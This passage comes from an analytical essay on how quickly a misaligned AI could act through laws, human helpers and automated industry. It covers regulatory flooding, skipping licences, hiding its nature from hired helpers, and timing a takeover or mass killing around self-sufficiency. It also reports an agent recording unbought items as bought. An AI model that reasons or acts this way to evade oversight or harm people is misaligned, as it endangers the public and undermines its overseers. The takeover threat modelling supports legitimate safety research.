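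Neither study proves that AI caused the increase, and it is hard to measure how many filings AI wrote. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Some of the extra cases may also come from people with good claims who couldn't previously afford to sue. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to a hint of this in Shah and Levy's results.

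So far, there is better evidence of extra work than of longer waits. The median time to a federal civil trial fell from 35.7 months in the year to June 2023 to 33.7 months three years later. This doesn't rule out longer waits, because a typical case that reached trial in early 2026 began in 2023, before most of the surge.

British officials report a similar problem. A lawyers' group cited in ifeng's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026) says that most complaints to local councils are now about ten times as long as they used to be, and that one ran to about 200 pages. London's transport authority received a record 4,769 information requests in a year, only 5 percent above the previous peak, so the length of each message may be a bigger burden than the number. Thomas (2026) describes a growing number of such messages in Newport, Wales, in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of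 staff workload*.

Researchers call the practice "agentic flooding", according to *The Guardian* (Kommersant, 2026). A misaligned AI could do it on purpose to keep regulators busy, though this would also delay its own applications at the same office. Officials have some defences. Some British bodies now limit the length of complaints, and Wiltshire's council is considering using AI to summarise them. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that a Canadian appeal judge has warned litigants that the courts have limited patience with irrelevant AI filings.

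### Emergency powers

Governments can move much faster when they decide something is urgent. In April 2025, the US Interior Department cited a national energy emergency to set a 28-day target for full environmental reviews, which it said usually took about two years. The target for shorter reviews, which could take a year, was 14 days. The following month, the department approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. The site already had old mine workings, and the owner still needed state permits before the mine could open.

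A few days before the Interior Department's announcement, the UK Parliament met on a Saturday to stop British Steel from closing its blast furnaces. It passed a law giving ministers power to direct the company's operations, and the law took effect the same day. In March 2023, the Swiss government used emergency powers to let UBS buy its failing rival Credit Suisse without a vote by either bank's shareholders. The banks agreed the deal over a weekend, but completing it took another 12 weeks.

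These cases suggest that much of the usual time is optional, because governments normally give people time to object and can take that time away. An AI can't declare an emergency itself, but officials might use emergency powers to speed up its projects if they thought the projects were vital to national security or the economy, and they could also use those powers against the AI.

### Slow governments

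Slow procedures also hold up people who want to regulate an AI or stop it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks political institutions are often right to be slow, because governments have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. But he worries that even the recent steps towards regulating AI are at least a year behind the technology.

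The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose AI models while they were still negotiating the rest. The law entered into force in August 2024, with most of its rules applying later.

Amodei wants the US government to have the power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe plane. If officials already had that power, they could use it without waiting for Congress. In medicine, he worries that a rush of AI-designed drugs could overload an approval process that already typically takes 7 to 8 years. Speeding up every government procedure would help with drug approval, but it would also remove some of the delays that a misaligned AI would face.

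Stopping an AI can be faster than passing a law. A US judge can issue a temporary order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side, and the order can last up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI company can switch off its own model without asking a judge. An AI that acted through companies with their own computers and lawyers would be harder to stop, because those companies could challenge each order. An appeal might take months, and the delay would help the AI if a court let the companies keep operating in the meantime.

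### When can an AI ignore a legal delay?

Breaking the law doesn't remove a delay when someone else, such as a supplier or a bank, insists on the right documents. Officials can also check a document against their own records, so a forged visa might not get an engineer across a border.

Other delays depend mostly on the threat of punishment. The medical-device company Edwards bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech without notifying the US government or observing the waiting period. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the two companies agreed to pay $12 million, the largest penalty ever for failing to file. Such a penalty may deter a company that expects to be in business for decades, but it would do little to deter an AI that expected to be beyond the reach of courts before it had to pay. The AI would still need a seller willing to take the risk.

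An AI may not need some procedures. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, so an AI that only wants to use its own invention can skip the 22-month wait for a patent, provided nobody else's patent covers it.

How much a licence requirement slows an AI that is willing to operate without one depends on how quickly officials would notice and respond. Suppose a licence takes 12 months to get, and an AI starts running a factory without one. Inspectors notice after four months and take another two to close it. If the AI needs the factory for only five months, the missing licence doesn't delay its plan. If it needs the factory for ten, it loses the factory after six, and officials start investigating who owns it.

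## How much do human helpers slow an AI that acts through people?

An AI without robots needs people to carry boxes, unlock doors and sign forms. Each time it asks, it waits while someone reads the message, does the work and reports back. Faster thinking hardly shortens a long exchange with one helper. But an AI can hold thousands of these exchanges at once, which no human manager can do.

### Where the time goes

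| Step | Example | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Finding someone | Ride-hailing driver in a city | Minutes |
| Finding someone | New employee | About six weeks |
| Persuading them | Email to a stranger | Usually no reply at all |
| Explaining the task | Written instructions | Minutes, plus time for questions |
| Waiting for a reply | Email between people who know each other | Often under an hour |
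| Doing the work | Taking a parcel across a city | About an hour |
| Checking the result | Looking at a photo | Seconds |
| Checking the result | Sending another person to look | Hours or days |

The hiring figure comes from two recruitment consultancies, the Josh Bersin Company and AMS, which put the average at 44 days in 2023. Simple jobs fill faster. The restaurant chain Chipotle says an AI recruiting assistant cut its hiring time from 12 days to 4. An AI can write the advert and read the applications almost instantly, but people still need time to see the advert, come to an interview and leave their current job.

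Replies are quicker when people already know each other. In a 2015 study of 2 million Yahoo Mail users, Farshad Kooti and colleagues found that half of all replies came within 47 minutes. That figure excludes unanswered emails, which matter more when the recipients are strangers. The marketing site Backlinko found that only 8.5 percent of 12 million emails asking strangers for a favour, such as a link to a website, got a reply. At that rate, an AI would need to send about 12 emails to expect one answer, though it could send them all at once.

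An AI could also pay people to be on call. In 2011, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at MIT paid online workers a small wage to wait for tasks, and could then gather a group of them within two seconds. This worked for small jobs on a computer. For physical work, helpers would also have to wait in the right place.

### A task with 20 exchanges

Suppose an AI needs 20 exchanges with an engineer to get a machine working. In each exchange, the AI thinks for one second and the engineer takes four hours to reply. The whole task takes 80 hours and 20 seconds, so even infinitely fast thinking would save only 20 seconds. A human manager who thought for ten minutes before each message would need about 83 hours, only 4 percent longer.

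The 80-hour figure also depends on the engineer answering day and night. An engineer who works eight hours a day has time for two exchanges a day, so the task takes ten working days.

The AI would save far more time by writing better messages than by thinking faster. If it answers most of the engineer's questions in its first message, five exchanges might be enough, and the task would take 20 hours. A phone call could save even more time. At 30 seconds per reply, all 20 exchanges would take about ten minutes, provided the engineer is standing next to the machine and nothing needs a new part.

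### Running 100 tasks at once

Now suppose the AI gives the same task to 100 engineers, each with their own machine. Each machine still takes about 80 hours, but the AI has all 100 working in that time. Doing the tasks one after another would take about 8,000 hours, or 11 months.

Fast thinking matters much more here than it did with one engineer. The 2,000 exchanges need 33 minutes of AI thought. A human manager thinking for ten minutes each time would need 333 hours, or over eight working weeks, so the AI would be at least four times as fast. A company could match the AI's speed by using several managers, but they would cost more and have to coordinate.

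Because reply times vary, the table below assumes that they average four hours and that a reply is equally likely to arrive at any moment, however long the AI has already waited.

| What the AI needs | Average time for 20 exchanges |
|---|---|
| A reply from one particular person each time | 80 hours |
| A reply from any one of ten people each time | 8 hours |
| 100 separate tasks, all finished | About 130 hours |
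| Replies from all 100 people before each new exchange | About 415 hours |

Asking several people to do the same thing reduces delays when any of them will do, as with delivery drivers, but not when the AI needs a particular company director's signature. If many people must all finish before anyone can continue, the plan moves at the pace of the slowest person, so adding helpers can make it slower.

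AI agents have also struggled to keep track of many requests. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before. The supplies arrived just in time. This looks fixable with better software, since keeping track of a few dozen orders takes little thinking.

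### Websites where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. Within two weeks, it reported 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on 20 February, when the oldest was about two weeks old. At least a third came through software connections instead of the web page, though people may have posted some of those. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart.

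Finding willing people was easy. The median listing drew 29 applications and paid $25 per worker. But the people or agents who posted the listings had filled at most about 2.4 percent of the 12,049 places on offer. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a single listing for a trivial social-media task could offer 500 places. Still, the site showed only 37 listings as completed, and 35 of those had no filled places.

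In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes) describes a $40 job collecting a parcel that attracted 30 applicants but was still not done. Most of these delays came after people had applied, so an AI that chose applicants promptly and paid reliably could probably do much better. Some listings may have been tests or jokes, since two offered about a million dollars.

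Checking the work adds further steps. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks advertised on 31 May, nearly all of them on RentAHuman. About 49 percent required physical action, 37 percent asked for a photo as proof and 31 percent asked workers to prove who they were. About 19 percent required work, availability or evidence on several occasions. By 31 May, the site or the people who posted the tasks had cancelled 404 of the listings.

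Accounts labelled as agents or bots asked for physical action in 75 percent of their listings, compared with 45 percent for accounts labelled human. But the 72 agent listings came from only 20 account names, so a few unusual users could explain the difference. Both studies recorded the listings at a single point in time, so neither could measure how long a successful hire took.

### Shops run by AI agents

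The longest experiments with AI managers come from Andon Labs, which also ran the office shop described earlier. People did the physical work in all of them.

| Experiment | What the AI controlled | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shops, second phase, 2025 | Stock, prices and customer service | Approved purchases, filled shelves | Few loss-making weeks |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | $100,000, stock, hiring and opening hours | Served customers, ran the shop floor | No profit by August |
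| Café in Stockholm, from April 2026 | $21,000, hiring, suppliers and orders | Made and served the food | Few customers by November |

In the office shops, Claude could compare suppliers online but couldn't pay them, so every purchase waited for a person. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that making Claude check prices and delivery times before answering customers was one of the most useful changes. Its delivery estimates became longer but more realistic. People still had to correct its bad decisions, including an offer to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

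At Andon Market, Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had job adverts online within five minutes, according to Claw Times. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna interviewed and hired staff, but also made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders. In *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the shop opened, Luna complained about suppliers who stopped replying.

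Luna's own delays could be much longer. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged training, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the lab then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, the lab's co-founder, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

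The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and sends the staff instructions through Slack. It arranged electricity, internet, suppliers and a permit for outdoor seating. But on some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. By mid-May, Mona had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. In November, the café was still making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and Mona's computing costs often matched or exceeded the day's revenue, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

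These experiments show that AI agents can already find people and get them to follow instructions. Many of the worst delays came from the agents' poor memory and planning, which may improve in newer models. The experiments are weaker evidence of how quickly a capable agent could organise people, because nobody ran the same shop with a human manager for comparison.

### Directing people through cameras and earpieces

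An AI could avoid most of the wait for messages by watching people and talking to them as they work. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, METR's Ajeya Cotra imagines people wearing head cameras and earpieces while they do unskilled work for an AI. The AI would supply the expertise, so it could hire almost anyone nearby instead of waiting for a specialist.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees that this could work in principle, long before robots could do every human job. But he thinks a whole economy run this way would need tens of millions of people, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if robots did most of the work. Lee's estimate is higher partly because helpers have to be where the work is. If a machine in a Chilean mine needs hands-on help, the AI's helpers elsewhere can't provide it.

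Lee also doubts that an AI would always know what to tell people. He suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because much of what the workers know has never been written down. Cotra replies that companies have good reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that a very capable AI could learn what was missing by trial and error. Her reply is persuasive for factories that already use AI heavily, but trial and error could still be slow when a chip takes months to make.

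### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

Better direction could help people produce more even if each task took as long as before. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. It gives no firm date but suggests the change could in principle happen "quite quickly", depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

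The estimate multiplies three gains. More productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. That makes 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. All three numbers look high for the first few years:

| Source of the gain | Forethought | Cautious estimate | Basis for the cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.25 | Trial of smart glasses in a warehouse |
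| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.4 | Differences between US factories |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 | Twice the workers sharing the same machines |
| Combined | About 10 | About 2.6 | |

For individual workers, Forethought relies on studies in which the best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Instructions can't give an average worker all of that advantage, because some of it comes from strength, practice or talent. In a trial that DHL reported in 2015, warehouse staff worked 25 percent faster when smart glasses showed them where to find each item. The trial was small and the software simple, so today's AI might do better.

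Forethought's factor of 3 for organisations assumes that the average firm could match the top ones. But top firms often have better machines and products as well as better managers. The economist Chad Syverson found that US factories near the top of their industry make about 1.9 times as much from the same inputs as those near the bottom. Going from the middle to near the top would therefore multiply output by only about 1.4. In an experiment in India, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave textile factories free management advice, which raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year.

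The United States could in principle double its number of manual workers by moving people from other jobs. Roughly 60 percent of its workers have professional, managerial, sales or office jobs, and a little over 20 percent work in construction, farming, repair, production or transport, so the second group would double if about a third of the first switched. But the new workers would also need tools and machines. By a common rule of thumb in economics, doubling the workers without adding machines raises output by about half.

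The cautious estimate may be too low if AI finds methods that no firm uses today. More machines would also eventually bring the last factor closer to 2. Still, a gain of 2 to 3 times in the first few years seems easier to defend than a gain of 10 times. Either gain would require millions of people to follow the AI's directions, so a misaligned AI could achieve it only after companies across the economy had adopted such systems.

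### Secrecy, distrust and refusal

An AI with something to hide has to leave out the purpose of its tasks when it explains them to helpers, which may lead to more questions. It also can't easily ask an expert whether the whole plan makes sense. Each new helper might report it. If each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 helpers reports it is 63 percent. Using more helpers to run tasks in parallel therefore saves time but makes discovery more likely.

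People who become suspicious may stop answering. In the example with 20 exchanges, suppose the engineer has a 2 percent chance of quitting at each one, and a replacement has to start from the beginning. The task then takes an average of about 100 hours instead of 80, plus the time needed to find replacements. With a 10 percent chance, it takes about 290 hours. Good records would reduce this delay by letting a replacement continue where the last person stopped.

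Distrust of AI slows a plan only if people know they are dealing with an AI. On RentAHuman in February, 300 of the 303 listings described the poster as human, including all 99 that came through software connections. Using a human name conceals an AI less well when a helper wants to meet or a bank checks the name against an identity document.

An AI that already manages a company's staff doesn't have to find or persuade helpers, and employees may carry out an unusual instruction because they assume that someone has approved it. But they also know what normal work looks like, so they may object. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how baristas objected when Mona, the AI manager, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, but the baristas rejected the idea because the eggs would probably explode.

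## How fast could an AI-run industry grow, and does takeover require one?

An AI with enough robots could do without human helpers, but it would first have to get them. If machines did all the work, industry could perhaps double its output about once a year. Today's economy would first need several years of slower growth while it shifted from making consumer goods to making machines. An AI would need an industry that could run itself to survive without people, but might not need one just to control them.

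### Machines that make machines

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that Leontief used it in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and that his forecast was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The US government still compiles these tables, and others that show how much equipment each industry owns.

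The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and needs no workers. In a year, one machine can make either one unit of steel or, using half a unit of steel, one new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To make 100 machines a year, this economy needs 100 machines to build them and another 50 to make the steel. It uses 15 of the 100 new machines to replace worn-out ones. The other 85 add to its stock of 150, so the economy grows by 57 percent a year. If it had another 150 machines making ice cream, it would have only 70 new machines left after replacements to add to a stock of 300, and growth would fall to 23 percent.

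The full calculation does the same for hundreds of goods at once. For each good,

output = amount used up in production + replacements + g × stock of equipment

where g is the growth rate. The fastest growth comes from the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible while everything the economy produces goes back into production.

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to 398 US industries in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumed that AI running in data centres replaced every worker, using a robot body costing $30,000 for physical jobs. If its work is valued at $30 an hour, a robot working almost without a break would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

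Binder's main estimates assume "emergency utilisation", which means that factories run day and night, as in wartime, and stop only for things like maintenance. Growth is then 0.79 a year. The rate compounds continuously, so output multiplies by 2.2 in a year. Delays in putting up buildings reduce it:

| Delay before new structures are useful | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
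| 1 year | 0.60 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 17 months |

A one-year delay in this table corresponds to roughly two years of construction, because builders add materials gradually and the average beam or pipe sits unused for only about half the construction time.

Binder's summary case assumes delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures, along with more expensive mining and energy. Growth is then 0.59 a year, and output doubles in about 1.2 years. If people consume part of the output, doubling might take 2.2 years.

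Faster thinking would hardly change these figures. Even if all labour, including thinking, were free, growth before delays would rise only from 0.79 to 0.85. Better thinking could matter much more if it led to better machines or quicker construction.

### Why delays don't stop growth

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the effect of delays with a simpler economy that makes only one good. If equipment takes L years to become useful, the equipment that starts work today was made L years ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate g then satisfies

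g = a × e^(−gL)

where a is the growth rate without any delay. With a at 0.79, a one-year delay cuts growth to 0.49 and a two-year delay cuts it to 0.37. Growth never reaches zero, because some equipment is always arriving. The fall is steeper than in the table because here everything arrives late, while in the table only structures do.

Delays matter more when the economy could otherwise grow faster. If an AI finds methods that double a to 1.58 but the delay stays at one year, growth rises by only about half, from 0.49 to 0.75. To double the growth rate, the AI would have to halve the delay as well.

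Part 3 leaves out order backlogs and permitting time. That makes sense for an economy that has been growing steadily for years, because its electrical transformer factories would have grown with the rest of it. It makes less sense at the start, when a buyer may wait 128 weeks for a transformer, mostly because other customers ordered first.

### Two assumptions that pull in opposite directions

The estimate assumes that robots and AI can already do every job in the supply chain. Otherwise, additional factories would soon be useless for lack of workers. Binder thinks this is why people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace what has worn out. The calculation doesn't show when, or whether, full automation will arrive. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the work shows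 rapid growth is possible but does little to show how likely it is.

The other assumption, that technology stays the same, probably makes the estimate too low. Part 3 lets production methods change, but still uses only technology that exists or once existed. An industry without people would not need offices or drivers' cabs. It could also return to methods that use more labour and fewer machines. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers can be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five if labour is nearly free and the older mill needs less equipment. With changes like these, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. He is confident about removing the offices, but less sure how far factories could switch to cheaper, shorter-lived equipment.

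Running out of oil could slow growth, because building enough factories and machines to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's reserves. The economy would grow at 0.50 a year before delays if it switched to nuclear power, and at 0.45 if it switched to solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader's objection that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is probably too high.

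Another reader, in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, suggested that the most advanced chips would be the main obstacle, because the industry that makes them is very complicated and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build far more chip factories. But he had not looked into it in detail, and his tables may count chips within larger industries. Cost is also a poor guide to which parts will be obstacles, because a missing part can delay a robot whether it costs $5 or $5,000.

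### Starting from today's economy

Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of US output, and construction makes up 4.7 percent. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery would make up 17.1 percent and construction 19.5 percent. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long this shift would take if full automation arrived today and people kept consuming at least as much as they do now.

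Production of machinery and metals could double within months because it starts from a low level. Energy production takes longest to double because the industry is already large and new power plants need a lot of equipment. With half of all output reinvested and a half-year delay on new equipment, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. At the steady growth rate of 0.59 a year, two doublings would take less than two and a half years. With less reinvestment and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

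Even if a misaligned AI didn't care whether people could still buy cars and furniture, it probably couldn't save much time by taking these things away. In Binder's model, reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machines can expand only so fast. Converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, partly because much of the surplus is housing, which is little use for making steel. Letting people put off buying durable goods makes a negligible difference, because these are less than 2 percent of consumption. Binder didn't test deeper cuts, such as those an AI might make if it were willing to let people go hungry.

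An AI might also start with only a small part of the economy. Binder has a simpler model for this, in which investors put a fixed share of national income each year into factories that run and copy themselves. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13 percent, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1 percent. For the United States, 0.1 percent is around $30 billion a year, which would be hard to spend on robot factories in secret.

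### Robots that double in a year, or in a week

The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought estimates that robots able to build more robots could double in number in about a year, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control them.

It gets this figure in two ways. The first compares US manufacturers' yearly output with the value of their buildings and machines. In 2022 they produced about $1 of output for every $2 of buildings and machines, so they would need about two years to produce output worth as much as those assets. Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut that to a year or less.

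The second method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year would do so in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI lowers it to about one year. Forethought gives this method less weight.

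The agreement with Binder's estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two estimates could easily share the same mistakes. Forethought thanks Binder and a colleague for suggesting the first method, and both estimates rely on US data about the value of equipment.

Forethought then argues that growth would speed up, because robots would become cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience. In the economy as a whole, production has had to double about three times to halve costs. If robots follow the same pattern, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on. After 18 doublings, or just under six years, the number of robots would double in less than a week. By then there would be 262,144 times as many robots as at the start, so this growth rate applies only to a world already very different from today's.

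Forethought cites animals as evidence that such speeds are physically possible. In good conditions, a population of fruit flies can double in days and a population of rats in about six weeks. This shows that something complicated can copy itself quickly, but not that an industry can, because fruit flies find their food ready to eat, while robots would have to mine ore, refine it and make chips from sand. In a discussion of Forethought's estimate, one reader raised the time a solar panel takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. Another replied that better technology could shorten this time, since plants such as duckweed also run on sunlight and can double in a day or two.

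Forethought says it is less confident than usual in these conclusions. The one-year estimate is better grounded because it starts from existing factories, while the estimate of days or weeks depends on technology that nobody has designed.

### Weak links

Many economists expect much slower growth, because the tasks that are hardest to automate would hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. They calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed:

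gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of the economy, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law. If thinking jobs made up a third of the economy and AI did them all infinitely well, output would rise by half.

Jones and Tonetti think an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 is more realistic, which makes the limit stricter than Amdahl's. At that value, output would rise by just under a fifth. Even if machines became infinitely good at 95 percent of tasks, it would rise only 3.6-fold.

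Binder gets a very different answer for the same case. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. His answer differs because he moves everyone who loses a job into the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves those tasks as they were. He seems right that many people would move, but an accountant can't quickly replace an engineer who repairs chip-making machines. A hostile AI would also need the people doing the remaining tasks to cooperate.

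In their longer simulations, Jones and Tonetti do let people change jobs, but automation itself takes a long time:

| If machines keep improving as | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|
| Machines in US business as a whole have | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 |
| Computers have | Nearly 10 percent a year by 2040, then an explosion before 2060 |

The explosion happens only if machines eventually take over every task, or all but a vanishing share. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth ends up at 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. These results suggest that the full automation Binder starts from could be decades away, but they don't contradict his growth rate.

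That conclusion depends on some fragile data. To find out how much work machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to research lists of tasks and estimate when each was automated. From the answers, they calculate that machines in US business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's estimates put the rate of automation at twice its true value, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

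Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, whereas in practice companies would have a strong reason to work on whichever task was holding everything up. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because he expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider. Both replies are plausible, but effort doesn't always remove a bottleneck quickly. Good robot hands, for example, have been slow to arrive even though companies have wanted them for a long time.

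The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti measure income, which includes childcare, haircuts and nursing, while Binder measures physical output. Factories can multiply even if haircuts don't get any faster. An AI trying to take power would care more about robots and electricity than about such services, so Binder's measure fits the takeover question better. But heavy industry also has weak links, which may include technicians who know why a particular machine keeps failing.

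Weak links could also make a takeover easier. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. For example, a person with an AI superhuman at programming could do great harm by hacking the financial system, without building any factories.

### What is self-sufficient AI?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AIs would be self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would have to keep power plants running, replace worn-out chips and eventually build new chip factories. They might also have to protect themselves against rare disasters such as solar storms.

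The definition covers robots and factories as well as intelligence, so an AI that knew how to run a power plant could still fail to meet it if people had never given it the robots to do so. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as fast as they can, so she doubts that getting the robots and factories in place would add more than a couple of years once the AI was capable enough.

A self-sufficient AI population need not grow quickly. A later issue of Planned Obsolescence separates three stages of automation in any industry:

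| Stage | What it means |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, machines can still produce something |
| Parity | Losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if people left |

AIs that had just reached the first stage in making and running AI systems might lose nearly all their output if people disappeared. Binder's growth rates apply to a point much closer to the last stage, where people are no longer useful anywhere in production.

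### Ten years or fifty?

In a 2026 debate, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median was 50 years, and he gave it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never happening.

Part of the disagreement is about robot hands. Lee points out that robots can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick something up without crushing it, because that takes exactly the right amount of force. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI controlling the robots. If so, better AI could make existing robot bodies useful. Binder offers some support for this. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s.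 These cases show that people can do a lot with crude hands, but they don't show that such hands are good enough for every job in a chip factory. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, though perhaps only after existing machines were fitted with bigger knobs.

He worries at least as much about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week may cost more than it earns. Short lifespans also slow growth. To double the number of robots in a year, factories have to add robots continuously at a rate of about 69 percent of the growing stock per year. If robots last only six months on average, factories also have to replace the stock twice a year, so they need to make nearly four times as many.

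Lee's main evidence is a delivery robot made by Starship. When he saw it at a university in Virginia six years earlier, it seemed to work well and looked about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He isn't sure why, though he suspects repairs and low profits. The example is a good reason not to assume that a working robot will spread quickly. But a company that earns little from delivering lunch has less reason to expand than one whose robots can build more robots.

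Once someone has a robot that can do everything a person can, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more. That isn't especially slow, since factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output would have to double between 12 and 13 times to reach 100 million a year, which would take more than 12 years even at one doubling a year. So his 50-year median must come largely from doubt that a good enough robot will exist soon.

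They also disagree about how much companies would gain by training AI on chip workers' unwritten know-how. Lee doubts that it would pay very well. If workers aren't what limits a factory's output, replacing them saves their wages but produces few extra chips. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from opening more factories, which is hard now partly because few people have the right skills. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that less profitable suppliers further up the supply chain might have little reason to automate. Cotra hopes that general-purpose robots will handle those jobs, just as one language model learned to write essays, write code and answer history questions.

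Lee and Cotra would both watch how quickly robots improve and how many robots factories make. Lee pays most attention to humanoids. If companies mainly buy specialised machines, he expects people to keep doing the last 1 to 5 percent of each job, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor. Cotra would count any kind of automation, and she wants someone to measure how many people AI systems still depend on.

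Most of this would be irrelevant if a very intelligent AI could direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee thinks it could take decades.

### Killing people or controlling them

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would eventually die too, because its power would fail or its chips would wear out with nothing to replace them. An AI that wants to survive therefore has a strong reason to wait. It might not have to wait for complete self-sufficiency if its existing equipment would last long enough for it to build the rest. For example, an AI whose power supply and robots could run for five years without people might take the risk if it needed three years to automate the remaining jobs. If it needed eight years, its equipment would probably fail before it finished.

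This reasoning gives no protection against an AI that doesn't care about surviving, or one that wrongly believes it is ready. A person could also use an AI to cause a catastrophe without considering whether the AI would survive it.

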